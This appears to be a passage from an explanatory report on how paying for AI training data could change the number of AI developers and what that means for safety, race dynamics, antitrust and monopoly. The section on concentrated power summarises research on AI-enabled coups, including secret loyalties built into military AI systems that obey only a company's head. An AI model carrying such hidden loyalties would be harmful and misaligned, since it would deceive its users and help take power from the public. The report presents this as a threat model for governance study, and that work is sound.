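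ICLE thinks regulators are focusing on the wrong danger. It argues that copyright law should settle whether AI companies pay publishers, and that competition law generally allows Google to license content from some publishers and not others. It is more worried that Google puts its own AI answers above every other result, while a standalone chatbot has no comparable way to reach people. If ICLE is right, a start-up could have all the data it needs and still be shut out of the market because it cannot reach users.

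### Training on users' posts

Some large developers don't need publishers' permission because their own users supply the data. The Commission says Google requires people who upload videos to YouTube to let it train AI on those videos, and doesn't pay them for this. YouTube's rules also bar other developers from training on the same videos.

Meta trains its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, though Europeans can file an objection. X changed its terms in 2024 to allow AI training on posts, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, bought X in 2025. Soon afterwards, X barred outside developers from using its posts to train large models.

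These rules don't always keep competitors out. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. A start-up might be able to do the same, but it would take a legal risk that Google does not face.

An outside developer may need more than the creator's permission to use a video. A teacher who owns the copyright in a lecture can publish it on YouTube under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. But YouTube controls access to the file, and its rules can still forbid developers to download such videos in bulk.

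### With and without a duty to pay

A duty to pay outsiders could widen the lead of companies that own data, because they have less to buy. The size of this effect depends on what a start-up could have got without the duty. Suppose ten equally useful collections of text each cost $50 million to license. An established developer owns four, and publishers own the other six.

| Rules | Established developer gets | Start-up gets |
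|---|---|---|
| Training is free and no owner blocks access | 10 collections for nothing | 10 collections for nothing |
| Developers must pay, and every owner sells | 10 collections for $300 million | 10 collections for $500 million |
| Developers must pay, but the established developer won't sell | 10 collections for $300 million | 6 collections for $300 million |
| Training is free, but publishers charge for access and the established developer won't sell | 10 collections for $300 million | 6 collections for $300 million |

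Compared with free copying, a duty to pay costs the start-up $200 million more than it costs its competitor. But the last two rows are the same, because owners who can block developers effectively can charge for access or refuse it, whatever the law requires for training. Fair use lets a developer copy the material it can reach, but it doesn't require Reddit to supply its posts or X to reopen its data.

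In practice, publishers cannot block all scraping. Many bots ignore their restrictions, data brokers sell scraped pages cheaply, and large collections of old web pages already circulate. If courts ruled that developers need not pay for training data, a start-up could use much of this material without fear of a copyright claim, while a duty to pay would make using it risky or expensive. The duty therefore matters most for open web pages and old archives. It matters much less for private data, posts behind a login and live news, because companies already have reason to pay for access to them.

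Large platforms could also avoid much of a badly designed duty to pay for training data. If lawmakers required developers to get a licence but accepted the one in YouTube's terms of service, Google would owe its uploaders nothing, while a start-up would have to pay for similar videos from elsewhere. Lawmakers could instead give users a right to payment that they cannot sign away. If the established developer's four collections consisted of its users' posts, it would then owe them $200 million, and both developers would pay $500 million in the second row. But this right would not require the platform to sell its data to the start-up.

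Only a duty to give access would do that, and the EU has imposed one for another kind of data. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share search data with competitors and open its Android phone software to their AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years, at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to filter out more than 90% of the unique queries. A small competitor is less likely to see rare queries than common ones from its own users, so the filter would have removed much of what makes the data worth buying. The order covers Google's search records but not YouTube's videos, so a start-up that wants to train on those videos still needs Google's permission.

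## Whether fewer developers would make AI safer

A payment rule that drove some AI developers out of the market could affect safety as well as prices. With fewer rivals, the remaining developers might feel less pressure to hurry and test their models for longer. This would happen only if the fees removed developers that the others were racing, and if the others used the extra time to take more care.

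Hardly anyone has studied whether paying for training data affects AI safety by changing the number of developers. People who write about payment for data rarely discuss safety, although Vincent and colleagues ask AI safety advocates to support their proposal for collective bargaining over data because of concerns about concentrated power. Research on how the number of developers affects safety rarely mentions payment for data.

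### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

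A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds risk to the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the loss balance when

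s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if that formula gives more than 1. A team facing many rivals takes more risk because it would probably have lost anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
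|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. The teams are always safest when they know nothing about capability. AI developers publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are probably closest to the bottom row, where adding a team always adds risk.

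When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could overtake only by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is just as good, so it has no reason to overtake. But if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would gain by overtaking at just under 0.3. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is its lead divided by e. Here e is 0.5, so the leader needs a lead of at least 0.5 to take every precaution.

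### Who would drop out

In the bottom row of the table, fewer teams helps because the leader is likely to be further ahead. But the table assumes that all the teams draw their capabilities from the same range, whereas fees would mostly remove the weakest. Suppose five developers have capabilities of 3.0, 2.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If fees remove the bottom three, the lead and the chance of disaster stay the same. If fees remove the runner-up instead, the lead grows to 1.5 and the leader can take every precaution.

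At current prices, data fees wouldn't force out the second-place AI developer, because they are tiny compared with a frontier developer's computing budget. The developers most likely to give up are start-ups, university groups and developers that release their models for free, and most of these are not trying to build the most capable AI. Some might have become frontier developers later, as Anthropic did, so fees could still reduce the number of frontier developers in the future.

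Losing small developers could also make AI less safe, because people outside the large companies do some of the research on how models go wrong. To test whether novels about rogue machines make a model more likely to misbehave, a researcher has to train one model with the novels and one without. If each novel needed a licence, a university might not be able to afford the experiment, while a large developer could run it and keep the results private. The EU's copyright exception for research organisations already protects this kind of work, and other countries could copy it.

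The effect of losing open-weight developers is harder to judge, because it could reduce both misuse and outside scrutiny. Safety researchers can study open-weight models in detail, but anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Agreements among a few companies

Developers might also find it easier to agree to slow down if there were fewer of them. Four companies form six pairs that have to trust each other, while twenty form 190. Government inspectors would have fewer laboratories to visit, too.

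Competition does seem to discourage companies from slowing down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a wider agreement with countries such as China.

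*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Four consumers then sued those companies and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

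These talks suggest that there are already few enough frontier developers to negotiate. Removing start-ups would not bring the four companies in the lawsuit any closer to agreement. Their main obstacle is antitrust law, and officials would probably be more suspicious of such an agreement if fees had already kept new competitors out.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and officials are already suspicious. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senators did try earlier in 2026 to add a narrow exemption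 to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Most of the experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. If that is right, a small group of developers could use a safety agreement to protect its position while doing little about the risks.

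### Anthropic's six-week delay

Slowing a single leading developer may make little difference. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the trained model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay.

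*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining postpones dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that made the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued during the pause. The pause may matter more for Anthropic's position in the race. A passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

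Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The AI Futures Project expects this to matter more. Lifland writes that if Anthropic keeps waiting as progress speeds up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Researchers lose little time because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

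These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that licence fees would barely slow the leading developers. If Anthropic paid for a $50 million licence by buying less computing, it would lose about a day's worth of computing each year, far less than it lost in the interruption that the AI Futures Project thinks gained two or three extra days. If news publishers earned as much as the music industry, each of five developers might owe $4 billion a year. That equals about 80 days of Anthropic's expenses in early 2026 and could slow the company noticeably. But Amodei thinks developers need an extra year or two for alignment research, and Lifland thinks they need many years. A fee would also give developers no reason to spend the extra time on safety, and a company short of money might cut its safety research first.

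### Concentrated power

A long lead might let a developer take more precautions, but it could also give the developer's leaders dangerous power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI systems that outperform human experts to seize control of a country. Today, someone planning a coup needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many refuse, but a leader with enough AI workers and military robots could do without their cooperation.

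Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems sold to the army, which would appear to serve the army until the company's head gave them other orders. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons and break into computers.

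The danger of a coup would be greatest with a single frontier developer. If it were far ahead of its rivals, nobody outside the company would have the technical ability to check its systems for secret loyalties. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so one compromised model could affect both. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several companies and avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. They think the risk of a coup would still be serious with several equally capable developers, because one company's leaders could act alone.

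On this view, going from two frontier developers to one would be much worse than going from twenty small developers to ten. Fees at today's prices would be unlikely to drive out a frontier developer. But a small developer can matter if it has the skill to audit a large one, and some of that skill probably comes from training models. Governments could preserve some of this skill by paying for universities' licences or computing.

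Davidson and colleagues disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether a large lead is good. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the winner cares about avoiding disaster, so a lead lets it be careful. But the model counts any AI that works as intended as a success, which leaves out the possibility that the winner intends to seize power. How much weight to give each argument depends on whether people fear losing control of AI more than what its owners might do with it.

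Rivals may also push each other to be safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and journalists can sometimes have the same effect. If fees left only one employer, candidates who cared about safety could not choose a rival instead.

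Amodei has an interest in this argument, since it justifies his company's existence. He also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a company that gets ahead to improve safety also speeds up the field. It is therefore uncertain whether Anthropic's entry made AI safer overall. But if licensing costs had kept Anthropic out of the market in 2021, there would now be one fewer frontier developer and perhaps less competition on safety.

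### Does AI tend toward monopoly?

Licence fees will have little effect on the final number of frontier developers if only one or two can survive anyway. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two or more could. If one factory could make all the world's ping-pong balls, building a second would waste money, and competition could push prices too low for either to recover its construction costs. AI looks similar in one respect, because training a leading model is very expensive and answering one more question costs very little.

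The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be a natural monopoly. Like Radsch, they expect data from users to strengthen an early leader, and they think this will continue until nobody can catch up. They want governments to act early, for example by regulating prices or paying for public alternatives.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay published by the *Minnesota Law Review*. They argue that training the best model is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Each improvement at the frontier takes far more computing than the last, so a company that settles for a slightly weaker model can avoid most of the cost. Better methods also keep making the same performance cheaper to achieve. Their example is DeepSeek, which caught up with one of OpenAI's models in this way.

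Goldstein and Salib also think user data has become less important. Developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Building good practice problems therefore gives a company more of an advantage than having the most users. They add that some market power can be useful, because the hope of temporary profits encourages companies to innovate, and that price controls could do more harm than good.

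Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, are less confident that followers can keep up. They find that the ability to train leading models is concentrated in a few companies and countries, and think DeepSeek's efficiency reduced the advantage of large datasets and computing clusters but did not remove it. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to shrink because of rising computing costs, possible government centralisation and AI that speeds up its own development. But they note that more than twenty groups have trained some of the most expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before.

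Goldstein and Salib treat the market for training data separately, so their argument doesn't show what licence fees would do. A flat fee would reduce a follower's cost advantage. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. If a leader spends $900 million on computing, a follower could match its model a year later for $300 million. If each also owes $300 million for licences, the follower pays half as much as the leader instead of a third. Fees could therefore matter most if Goldstein and Salib are right that cheap followers keep the market competitive.

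Having fewer followers might not slow the race, though. A leader that expects others to copy its model within six months has to keep improving to earn a profit. Without followers, it could slow down, or it could use its larger profits to build its next model sooner.

### Training in other countries

If a country charges for training, some developers might train elsewhere, so the country could lose developers without reducing the number in the world. They might go to Japan, for example, which has a permissive copyright exception. But Marty and Warin point out that large-scale training needs specialised chips, enormous datasets and skilled people, which few countries have. A small developer that rents computing over the internet could move its training more easily than a large one could move its data centres, though the large one may already have data centres in several countries.

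A developer would be unlikely to move a training run to avoid a $50 million licence if the move cost more than that or delayed a new model. It would be more likely to move to avoid a bill in the billions or a court order against training. Even then, moving might not be enough, since the German ruling against Suno also covers training in the United States.

The effect on safety depends on whether a company moves only its training abroad or leaves entirely. If an American company trains a model in Japan but keeps its offices and researchers in California, American regulators can still demand documents and send in evaluators. They would have much less power over a company that left. Training in more places could also make a model harder to protect from theft, which was one of the problems Anthropic wanted time to solve.

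Fees might also narrow the American lead over China without any company moving, as the Justice Department fears. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If fees reduced American developers' computing budgets and Chinese developers paid nothing, the Americans might feel they had even less time for precautions. This effect would be small at present prices.

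A levy on AI services, like the one Mensch proposes, would give developers no reason to train elsewhere, though Chinese companies would still owe nothing on what they earned at home.
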